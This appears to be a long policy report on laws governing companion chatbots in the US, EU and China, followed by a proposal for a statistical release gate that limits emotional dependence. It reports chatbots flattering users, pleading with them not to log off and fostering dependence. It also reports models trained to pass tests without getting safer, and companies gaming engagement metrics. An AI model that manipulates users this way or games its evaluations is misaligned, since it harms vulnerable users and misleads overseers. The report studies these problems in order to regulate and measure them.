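SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Under LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company has to disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would take it for a human, or if the company knows the user is a minor. New York requires the notice whatever the user believes. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires it at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and every three hours in a long one. The EU AI Act will also require disclosure from 2 August 2026, unless it is obvious that the chatbot is artificial.

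New York's definition of a companion is narrower than California's. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*, a system counts as a companion only if it remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. A company could argue that the law doesn't cover a chatbot that never asks such questions unprompted.

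SB 243 also requires a reminder to take a break, but only for known minors and only every three hours. Few companion users chat that long without stopping, and the evidence that such reminders work is weak.

As written, Adam's Law will leave California without a statutory break reminder for children for the first six months of 2027. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors when it takes effect on 1 January, but the usage reminders that replace them do not start until 1 July.

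A crisis protocol is the only safeguard that both California and New York require as a condition of offering a companion chatbot. In California, a companion chatbot may not engage with users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring people to crisis services. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a similar protocol. Neither state requires the company to show that its protocol works.

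From July 2027, companies must also tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the office will publish the data. SB 243 requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts. Lawmakers could have required a similar yearly count of users with signs of dependence but did not, even though the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written before the final vote, gives "emotional manipulation risks" as the problem the bill addresses. The law also does not prohibit a character from begging an adult not to log off.

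### Limits on engagement techniques

Adam's Law regulates product design much more closely. Lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the default settings for children limit chats to one hour at a time and two hours a day, turn off push notifications, and prevent the chatbot from carrying memories between conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The daily limit equals the average daily use that Character.AI reports for all its users.

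Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- discouraging a child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return often
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going

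A character that pleads with a child to stay would clearly fall under the first item. It is less clear whether that item covers a character that says it has one more thing to tell the child, though this tactic kept people longest in the goodbye experiments.

New York's Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans much of the same behaviour in stricter terms. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) applies to any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in natural language, so it covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT. With minors, the system may not flatter, make emotional appeals, imply a personal relationship or ask unprompted questions about feelings. The attorney general can ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

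One clause deals with engagement optimisation directly, but it bans only replies that optimise engagement in a way that overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could still train a chatbot to prolong conversations with teenagers, as long as the guardrails held and the replies avoided the other banned features.

The two states also treat occasional failures differently. California requires reasonable measures, so a company that tests carefully and still lets through a few flattering replies may comply. New York makes it unlawful to provide the feature at all. Article 48 doesn't specify how to count violations. If a court counted each flattering reply as one, a chatbot that sent New York teenagers 100 flattering replies out of 100,000 a day would expose its company to a maximum penalty of $2.5 million a day.

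The New York law's memory rule could also interfere with coaching. A chatbot may not use anything a minor told it about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. An app that taught a 16-year-old a breathing exercise for exam nerves on Monday couldn't ask on Wednesday whether the nerves had eased. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) advises digital health companies to check whether the law covers their tools.

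Adults get more protection from the EU's rules than from either state's, at least on paper. Article 5 of the AI Act bans an AI system if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
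- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. A clingy reply to a goodbye easily meets the first condition and perhaps the next two. But the replies in the goodbye experiments took up only a minute or two of people's time, which isn't significant harm. The Act's preamble counts harm that builds up over time, so a regulator would have a better case against an app that used such replies every night on a user who was losing sleep and friends, though the regulator would have to prove that the app caused those losses.

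Article 19 of China's final rules requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanised Interactive Services*.

### Assessing dependence before and after release

Adam's Law is the first of the state laws described here to require testing before release. From July 2027, a company must complete a risk assessment before it offers Californians a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children can use. The company must summarise its test results for each type of harm, cite the public benchmarks it consulted and describe any tests of its own. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found.

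The list of harms doesn't include emotional dependence, which would count only if it amounted to "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child". That standard could miss harm to a susceptible few, which research suggests a chatbot can cause while leaving most people unaffected. For example, a company that found a new version made 1% of lonely children much more dependent could argue that a reasonable child would not be harmed.

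Independent audits come closest to a release gate. Companies need a first audit by January 2029 and another every two years. They also need one before releasing a substantial modification if their own assessment shows an increased risk to children. A worse score on a test of emotional reliance could therefore delay a launch if the company treated the score as a child safety risk. But the auditor checks whether the company has set up and followed the required practices, and the text does not make release depend on the auditor's findings.

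Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue don't need audits. Character.AI took in about $5.3 million in August 2026, or roughly $64 million a year at that rate, so it would be exempt even if it let children back into open-ended chat. The audits will mainly apply to large companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Families can't sue over a missing risk assessment, because the law lets them sue only over violations of duties such as the default settings and the limits on behaviour.

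California came closer to a release gate in 2025. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) describes a bill that would have banned companies from offering chatbots to under-18s unless they could ensure that the chatbots couldn't have sexual conversations or encourage self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no number of clean test conversations can prove that a chatbot will never do something. A maximum failure rate would have been easier to meet. The bill's conditions also didn't cover emotional dependence.

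China's rules address emotional dependence most directly. Five government bodies issued them in April 2026 in response to risks that included emotional dependency, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), which lists safety assessments and anti-addiction measures among the duties. Xinhua (2026) reports that platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use.

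The December 2025 draft was more specific about measurement. It would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene when someone showed extreme emotions or addiction. It also proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Providers would also have needed a security assessment at launch, after major changes, and when a service reached 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The final Article 13, in Digital Policy Alert's summary, requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and take emergency measures.

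The scope also changed between the two texts. The draft covered any service that simulated a human personality and interacted emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that the rules' impact would depend on whether this covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final Article 2, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, applies to "continuous" emotional interaction, which makes it easier for the provider of a general chatbot to argue that the rules don't cover it.

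Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), think the final measures should add an advance risk test and take users' mental state into account when deciding who counts as vulnerable. This suggests that the existing safety assessments don't yet test how a service will affect vulnerable users.

### Bills in Congress and the Digital Fairness Act

The US has no federal law on companion chatbots. The leading bill, the GUARD Act, would ban companies from giving minors access to AI companions and require age verification for every chatbot user. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* adds that chatbots would have to disclose that they are AI at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. A conversation lasting two and three-quarter hours would include six disclosures, compared with one under New York's Article 47.

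The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026. In June it was still waiting for a full Senate vote, with no date set (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

Several other bills face the same deadline. *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* (Nhando, 2026) compares GUARD with the CHATBOT Act, which would let minors keep their access but add parental controls and consent requirements. In June, senators introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, whose sponsor named "unhealthy emotional dependence" as one of his concerns (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A bill introduced in July would require parental safeguards and ban romantic interactions with children (News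 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

States have been far more active. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year and includes user engagement optimisation among the categories it sorts them into.

The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act could deal with engagement techniques more directly than the AI Act does, since the European Commission has named dark patterns and addictive design among its targets. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, which usually takes well over a year.

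### Therapy claims

Coaching apps face separate rules if they claim to provide treatment. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed professionals there may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it make treatment decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada bars companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires disclosure and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data.

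These laws regulate who may offer therapy and what companies may claim, but they don't require evidence that users get better or can stop using the app. A company in Illinois may be able to offer much the same conversations if it calls them wellness support.

At the federal level, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly regulates software intended to treat a disorder as a medical device, but mostly doesn't review products that only promote general wellbeing. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed what evidence the agency should require for generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA hadn't authorised any at that point.

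Adam's Law makes the FDA's decisions more important because it bars companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child unless their makers designed them for that purpose and the FDA regulates them as medical devices. A therapy app for teenagers will need to either avoid anything that looks like treatment or go through the FDA's process. Woebot's founder blamed the cost and difficulty of that process for Woebot's closure.

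### Investigations, lawsuits and fines

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release, matters that these laws leave out. *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*, a conservative opinion piece in The Western Journal, quotes the commission as wanting to find out how the firms "measure, test, and monitor" negative effects. The FTC was using a power to gather information, so it wasn't accusing any of them of breaking the law. Luka, which makes Replika, wasn't among the seven.

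The FTC has since opened a consumer protection investigation. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Those topics may or may not include emotional dependence.

States have sued AI companies under general consumer protection laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, partly over a mass shooting. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. If the states win, courts could impose limits on engagement that no legislature has passed.

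In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had deliberately designed social media features to addict children, which shows how much money may be at stake. By comparison, New York's maximum penalty of $15,000 a day under Article 47 comes to about $5.5 million a year, roughly one month of Character.AI's revenue.

Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of a romantic role-play relationship with a chatbot. They also settled with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and kept the terms private. In another case Nhando describes, the family of 13-year-old Juliana Peralta alleged that she developed an intense emotional dependency on a character within three months of opening her account. Because of the settlements, no court ruled on whether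 the chatbots' design caused these deaths.

The Raine family's case against OpenAI shows how a company's own measurements can become evidence. The family alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, some with over 90% confidence, and that ChatGPT never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. A lawyer might advise a company not to measure dependence at all, because a record of the problem makes inaction harder to defend. Mandatory testing would remove this incentive not to measure.

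Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the developer of Replika, €5 million in April 2025, two years after its order against the app. It found that Luka had no valid legal basis for processing users' data and no effective age checks. The authority had been concerned about emotionally vulnerable people from the start, but it could punish only breaches of data protection law.

### Objections on speech, privacy and cost

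Rules about what a chatbot may say can be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. New York bans chatbots from flattering minors or presenting replies to them as the chatbot's own opinions, and a court could see this ban as state control over the content of speech. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the wording leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The industry group Tech:NYC also objected to the law's "vague language", according to Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026).

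The courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case said she wasn't prepared to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that stage, and the case settled before an appeal court could consider the question. The federal government may bring the question back to court. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on free speech and interstate commerce grounds. Laws that limit notifications or session length are probably easier to defend than bans on flattery, because they apply regardless of what the chatbot says.

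The privacy objection to treating children differently is that a company has to check everyone's age to do it, and people tell companion chatbots things they wouldn't want linked to an identity document. The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still has privacy and free expression concerns about the revised GUARD Act. To limit the harm to privacy, California relies mainly on an age bracket supplied by the phone's operating system or app store, and New York requires at least one age-checking method that avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. Monitoring for dependence also raises privacy concerns, because a company has to analyse intimate conversations to find the signs.

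The American Innovators Network argued that a California bill closely related to Adam's Law would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, while the Children's Advocacy Institute thought it did too little for children, according to the California Assembly's *AB 2023*. The audit exemption addresses much of the start-ups' complaint, but it also covers small companion apps, some of which offer little except emotional attachment. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which will have to pay for audits, publicly supported Adam's Law.

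Differences between state laws make compliance more expensive. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) warns that a patchwork of laws complicates compliance without protecting children, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. For example, a company must remove an older teenager's chat memory after 12 hours in New York but may keep it, with controls, in California. A company could more easily reuse a pre-release test of dependence under different laws, because Adam's Law already accepts a risk assessment done for another law if its scope and effect are substantially similar.

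## Designing a release gate for emotional dependence

No law sets a limit on how much dependence a new version may cause, so a company that wants a release gate has to design its own. The gate described here has three stages. The company first tests a new version in simulated conversations, then tries it on a small share of users, and after the release keeps a comparison group on the old version for several months. Drug regulators and companies that run many A/B tests have already worked out most of the statistics. The harder problems are measuring a rare outcome and making sure the company abides by the result.

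### Which changes count as a release

A gate that covered only new models would be easy to get around. A company can make a companion clingier by editing a line of its system prompt, the standing instructions that set how the character behaves. It can also lengthen the companion's memory, give it a warmer voice or have it send more notifications. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that no launch should be considered small.

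But testing every wording fix for months would be impractical. A workable rule is to run the simulated conversations on every change, since they take little time. A change would also need a trial with users if it affects the companion's manner, its memory or how it contacts people, or if the simulated scores get worse.

Removing a feature or a model should count as a release too. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases from 19 platforms in which a company changed, restricted or shut down a companion. When the changes took effect, posts in related Reddit forums expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts. The reaction tended to be worse when the change took away more of what sustained the relationship, and when the company gave users less help with the transition. These results probably overstate the effect of a typical change because, apart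 from shutdowns and losses of access, the study included only changes that users had already reacted badly to.

A removal may lower dependence and still hurt already dependent users, so it needs a different test. Do and colleagues suggest assessing four things in advance: how much of the relationship the change interrupts, how vulnerable the users are, how well the company explains the change, and what help it offers. A company can improve the last two at little cost. In an experiment they cite, people, especially the most attached, felt less loss if they were warned before an AI interaction ended. The gate could therefore require a minimum notice period and a way for users to export their chats.

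### Simulated conversations

The first stage is an offline evaluation with long simulated conversations, because flattery and clinginess can build up over many messages. The simulated users should return over several days and say goodbye at the end of each session. The company should test the whole app, including its memory and character instructions, and run the same simulated users on the old version for comparison.

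Existing public tests are a useful start but too small and too short to serve as a gate. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading models on 809 measures of whether a chatbot supports or undermines people's wellbeing. The models avoided the harmful behaviours in only 53.1% of evaluations. An AI judge scored the conversations and agreed with the majority of human experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed.

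The project ran 48,540 conversations of six turns each, or six conversations per measure for each model. A chatbot that pleaded with users in one conversation out of ten would show no pleading in six conversations more than half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53), so a company would need far more conversations on the few measures that concern dependence.

Passing this stage should only earn a version a trial, since good test scores may not mean less dependence among users.

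### The trial and its decision rule

The trial is an A/B test of the new version against the old one. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify uses such tests to decide whether to ship a change. Its teams choose success metrics, which the change should improve, and guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set amount. They ship the change only if at least one success metric improves and every guardrail passes.

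A companion app could keep retention as a success metric and use the share of users with signs of dependence as a guardrail. Spotify also checks that the experiment worked, for example that the two groups are the expected size. A companion app should also check that the same share of each group answers its surveys. Otherwise, a version that drives unhappy users away could look harmless.

For the dependence guardrail, the rule is

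release only if: rise in dependence + 1.96 × standard error < margin

The left-hand side is the top of the 95% confidence interval, roughly the largest rise still compatible with the data. The margin, called the non-inferiority margin, is the largest rise the company will accept. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tells drug companies to fix the margin before a trial starts and to justify it on clinical and statistical grounds.

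The FDA used a rule like this for diabetes drugs from 2008. A company had to compare heart attacks, strokes and heart-related deaths in patients who took its drug and in those who didn't (Turner, 2020, *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*). Before approval, the top of the confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company usually had to run another large trial after approval to show it was below 1.3.

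A release gate could copy this design, with a loose margin for the short trial and a tighter one for the months that follow. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment. From that baseline, a ratio of 1.8 allows a rise of 0.12 percentage points, to 0.27%, and a ratio of 1.3 allows a rise of 0.045 points, to 0.195%.

These ratios come from heart disease, and nobody has established how much extra dependence is tolerable. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, a rise of 0.045 percentage points would be 540,000 people. A company of that size could measure smaller rises and should probably set a smaller margin.

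### Why "no significant rise" is a weaker test

Companies often use a more lenient rule that blocks a version only if it is significantly worse. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* describes this rule as an option in the company's testing software and notes that it doesn't increase the number of users a test needs. But the rule also lets a company pass more easily by collecting less data.

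For example, OpenAI reported that the emotional reliance score of its larger voice model, GPT-Live-1, fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on real prompts, and called the fall not statistically significant. With independent samples, it would be significant at about 270 prompts per version. If OpenAI used 200, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in the share of bad replies would run from −1 to 13 points. That interval includes zero, so the result isn't significant, but it also includes a 12-point rise, which would double the share of bad replies.

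The model would fail a gate with a margin of 2 points, because 13 points is far above that. To have an 80% chance of passing a model exactly as good as the old one, OpenAI would need about 4,100 prompts per version, which is a lot but feasible for an automated test.

The next table applies both rules to invented trials with users, with a margin of 0.045 points.

| Users per group | Dependent, old version | Dependent, new version | 95% interval for the rise (points) | "No significant rise" rule | Gate |
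| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 0.15% | 0.20% | −0.032 to 0.132 | Ship | Hold |
| 116,000 | 0.15% | 0.20% | 0.016 to 0.084 | Hold | Hold |
| 116,000 | 0.15% | 0.15% | −0.031 to 0.031 | Ship | Ship |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15% | 0.165% | 0.004 to 0.026 | Hold | Ship |

The new version is equally bad in the first two trials, but it passes the lenient rule when the trial is small. In the last trial, the rise is almost certainly real, but the gate allows it because it is well within the margin. Spotify avoids this by applying both rules to its guardrails, so a significant decline counts against a change even if it is small. A companion app company could do the same, or have someone review such cases.

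### How many users a trial needs

Dependence is rare, so a trial needs a lot of people to detect a change in it. The usual formula for the number of users in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of dependent users on the old and new versions. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. For a rise from 0.15% to 0.195%, the formula gives about 133,000 users per group. Even groups that large would contain only about 200 dependent users on the old version and about 260 on the new one.

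The gate requires slightly different sample sizes because it is meant to rule out a rise. To have an 80% chance of passing a version that changes nothing, it needs about 116,000 users per group with a margin of 0.045 points, but only about 16,000 with a margin of 0.12. The smaller sample is a good reason to use the looser margin first.

All these figures assume that the company can identify dependent users perfectly. Suppose it instead uses a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. The false positives largely cancel out when the two groups are compared, but they add so much noise that detecting the same rise takes about 630,000 users per group.

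More guardrails also require more users. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it passes all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Schultzberg and colleagues show that the company should correct for this by raising the power of each test. With a 96% chance of passing each guardrail, it passes all five at least 80% of the time, but the trial needs about 75% more users.

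The largest companies have enough users for samples of this size. Two groups of 630,000 would be about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI has blamed the imprecision of its online measurements partly on the relatively small size of its A/B tests, which it could increase.

### A holdout for slow effects

After a version passes the trial, the company releases it to almost everyone but keeps a random holdout group on the old version for months. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms that rank posts or videos. These platforms typically judge a launch after one or two weeks but run holdouts for six to twelve months.

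Short-term and long-term results can be opposite. Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. *Early Detection of Long Term Evaluation Criteria in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019) describes a new advertising layout that raised revenue per user by 2.2% in its first two weeks. After three months it was clearly behind the old layout, because users liked it less and more of them left.

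Such reversals seem to be rare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathered evidence from experts at 15 platforms, most of whom weren't very worried about reversals. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the paper lists changes to content quality as one exception, and these are probably the closest equivalent to changing what a companion says. Its evidence also concerns business measures such as visits and revenue, so it doesn't show whether reversals are also rare for dependence.

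An effect that doesn't reverse can still grow. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If dependence grew at that rate, with the gap to its final level halving every month, a two-week trial would pick up only 29% of the eventual effect, while a three-month holdout would pick up 88%. The short trial can screen out only versions that do large and rapid harm, and the holdout has to detect the rest.

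The choice of survey questions matters as much as the length of the holdout. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes usually shift broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Detecting even a 0.05 shift takes about 6,300 people per group. When Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in a six-month holdout test of a major feed change, it found no difference in wellbeing. One platform at the workshop advised that "a narrow scope works" because it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but could hardly improve their general wellbeing. A companion app should likewise ask whether people have tried and failed to cut down, or lost sleep because of the app, instead of relying on questions about life satisfaction.

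The company should also examine heavy users, new users and teenagers separately, because a 1% change on average may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. It has to name these groups before it sees the results, because if it searches through many groups afterwards, it is likely to find a worrying or reassuring result in one of them by chance.

*SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, reports that companies leave many holdouts running for a long time and then end them without learning anything. It recommends holdouts only where there is a clear question to answer, which a release gate provides. Companies also tend to keep changing one of the versions during the experiment, which makes the result hard to interpret. The old version should stay fixed except for urgent safety fixes, which both groups should get.

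If the company releases further versions in the meantime, the holdout measures their combined effect, which is useful because small rises add up. If each release increased the dependent share by 0.045 percentage points, ten releases would take it from 0.15% to 0.60%, even though each one stayed within the margin when compared with the version before it.

### What a small app could do

Tolan has a little over 250,000 monthly users, too few to fill two groups of 133,000. A small company could instead survey its heaviest users, among whom dependence is probably more common. If 5% of them are dependent, detecting the same relative increase, to 6.5%, takes about 3,800 people per group. Drug companies use the same approach. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, the FDA advises that trials can be smaller if they enrol patients with a high rate of serious events.

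The company should choose heavy users by how much they chatted before the trial, since the new version may change how much they chat. It should also include newcomers, because people who have used a companion heavily for a year may already be as attached as they are going to get. A trial limited to heavy users also wouldn't show whether the new version turns light users into heavy ones.

Comparing average scores on a dependence questionnaire requires even fewer people, because it uses each person's score, not just whether it is above a cutoff. About 390 people per group are enough to detect a rise of 0.2 standard deviations. But an average can hide serious harm to a few people.

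Small companies could also pool their data. The FDA let drug companies combine heart data from several trials to meet its limit. Five apps that gave the same questionnaire to 800 heavy users per group would have a combined 4,000 per group. The combined result would show whether their updates tended to increase dependence, but one harmful update could go undetected if the other four were harmless.

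Outside tests would save a small company the cost of building its own. ImpactBench is open, and *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a set of simulated users, characters and conversations for auditing companion apps, which its developers plan to release. But a company can't yet use these tests to see how it compares with its rivals. According to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), there is no reproducible way to compare the safety of companion apps already on the market under identical conditions.

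A company that can't measure dependence can still avoid its most obvious causes. It could send a fixed, neutral reply to every goodbye and let users choose whether to receive notifications.

### Who decides

A gate is of little use if the people who want to launch can overrule it, as OpenAI overruled its tone team when it released the sycophantic HH update.

Before a trial starts, the company should write down its measures, the margin, the number of users, the length of the trial and what it will do in response to each possible result. It should give a dated copy to someone outside the company. Otherwise the team could run three questionnaires and report the one that looks best. Setting the margin is partly a value judgement, so clinicians and users, not only statisticians, should have a say in it.

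The person or panel making the final decision should be outside the growth team, and their pay shouldn't depend on how much people use the app. Drug trials offer a model for this too. The FDA's 2020 draft guidance on diabetes drugs, which Turner summarises, says that companies should have independent committees oversee the trials' safety findings.

*AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for testing changes to recommendation algorithms. The system blocks a change outright only when a guardrail metric gets severely worse, and it refers moderate declines to human reviewers so that it doesn't reject too many good ideas. A release gate for dependence could do the same, provided the reviewers aren't on the team trying to release the new version. Reviewers should be able to hold back a version that passed the tests but seemed manipulative, but not to release one that failed.

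The gate needs rules for emergency exceptions, and a competitor's launch shouldn't qualify as an emergency. If the current version gives dangerous replies to suicidal users, the company shouldn't wait weeks to replace it. It could release the fix immediately, provided a named person approves it in writing, the approval expires after, say, 30 days, and the usual trial begins straight away.

The company should then publish the rates for both versions, the confidence interval, the margin and the number of users or prompts, whether a version passes or fails. Without the number of prompts, which OpenAI left out of its voice report, readers can't tell how large a decline a test could have missed. An outside auditor could check the raw counts, confirm that the company set the margin before it had the results, and test the chatbot on conversations the company has never seen.

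### Colder chatbots and paternalism

A team afraid of failing the gate might make its chatbot colder than necessary, and lonely users would lose a source of comfort. But a chatbot can be warm and still encourage people to spend time with others, as in OpenAI's example of a good reply. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship in Chinese and English, is designed to distinguish real support from a show of warmth. Real support includes knowing when to challenge someone, and the leading models fall short mostly in this skill.

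The company can also require that users feel helped, so that a version that is too cold fails as well. Some people may still miss a more effusive companion, which is a drawback of the gate.

A release gate is less open to the charge of paternalism than a time limit, because it restricts what the company may release and leaves adults free to use the app as much as they like. It would still be paternalistic if it treated ordinary fondness as a problem. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues sensibly didn't count someone as dependent for calling the chatbot a friend, enjoying role-play or having very long conversations. They also didn't count long emotional conversations if the person had other support and was coping with daily life.

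Knox and colleagues define harm partly by comparing a companion with a more responsibly designed one. A trial similarly compares two versions of the same product. If the gate blocks the more absorbing version, adults who would knowingly choose it lose that option but keep the version they already have.

### False alarms and models that pass the test

With 80% power, one harmless version in five fails its first trial. Doubling the size of both groups cuts this to about one in 50, so a company could extend the trial instead of abandoning the version. It has to decide in advance how many times it will check the results, because if it can keep testing until a version passes, a harmful version will eventually get through by luck.

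The FDA's experience shows how burdensome a strict gate can be. It introduced its limits after a 2007 analysis linked one diabetes drug to heart attacks, though many researchers criticised that analysis. Companies then ran large trials, none of which showed an increased risk to the heart. In 2020 the FDA stopped recommending that every new diabetes drug rule out a fixed level of risk, and said the trials had given millions of patients reassuring information. Some trials had also shown that a drug protected the heart, which nobody would have known without them. A company could likewise relax its gate if several years of holdouts showed no rise in dependence.

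Developers may also train a chatbot to pass the test without making it safer for users. OpenAI's voice models improved greatly on artificial prompts about emotional reliance but not on real ones. Keeping the test conversations secret and changing them regularly would help, but basing the final decision on what happens to users would be a better safeguard.

User measures can be gamed too. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a company that learns that people who are active after seven days tend to stay long term. It then sends everyone a notification every seven days, which raises seven-day activity without making anyone more likely to stay. A companion company that counted how often people delete and reinstall the app could improve its figure by making the app harder to delete. A companion company should therefore use several measures, and email its surveys so that the chatbot has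 less chance to influence the answers.

### Speed and competition

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a six-month holdout would still be running when the next two arrived. The company can still release each version once it passes the simulated conversations and the trial, and the holdout then determines whether it stays. The gate therefore shortens people's exposure to harms that develop slowly, but doesn't prevent it. Withdrawing a version after six months may also distress people who have become attached to it. Where many users are isolated or young, a longer trial before release is worth the delay. Online platforms' experiments typically last three days to three months, so a three-month trial would be at the long end of the usual range.

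The gate could also increase total harm if it drove users to a careless rival that has no gate. When the companion app Soulmate closed, its users often tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. Users are less likely to leave because of a gate than it may seem, since it doesn't require an app to become less engaging than it is now. It only stops the company from gaining users by making them more dependent.

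Restraint may also reduce engagement less than a short test suggests. When YouTube started recommending fewer "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group. Companion apps may not see the same recovery, since a dependent user can be a very loyal customer. A company with a gate could then be at a lasting disadvantage that it can't remove on its own. A law that applied the same gate to every large companion app would remove most of that disadvantage, but regulators would first have to agree on how to measure dependence.
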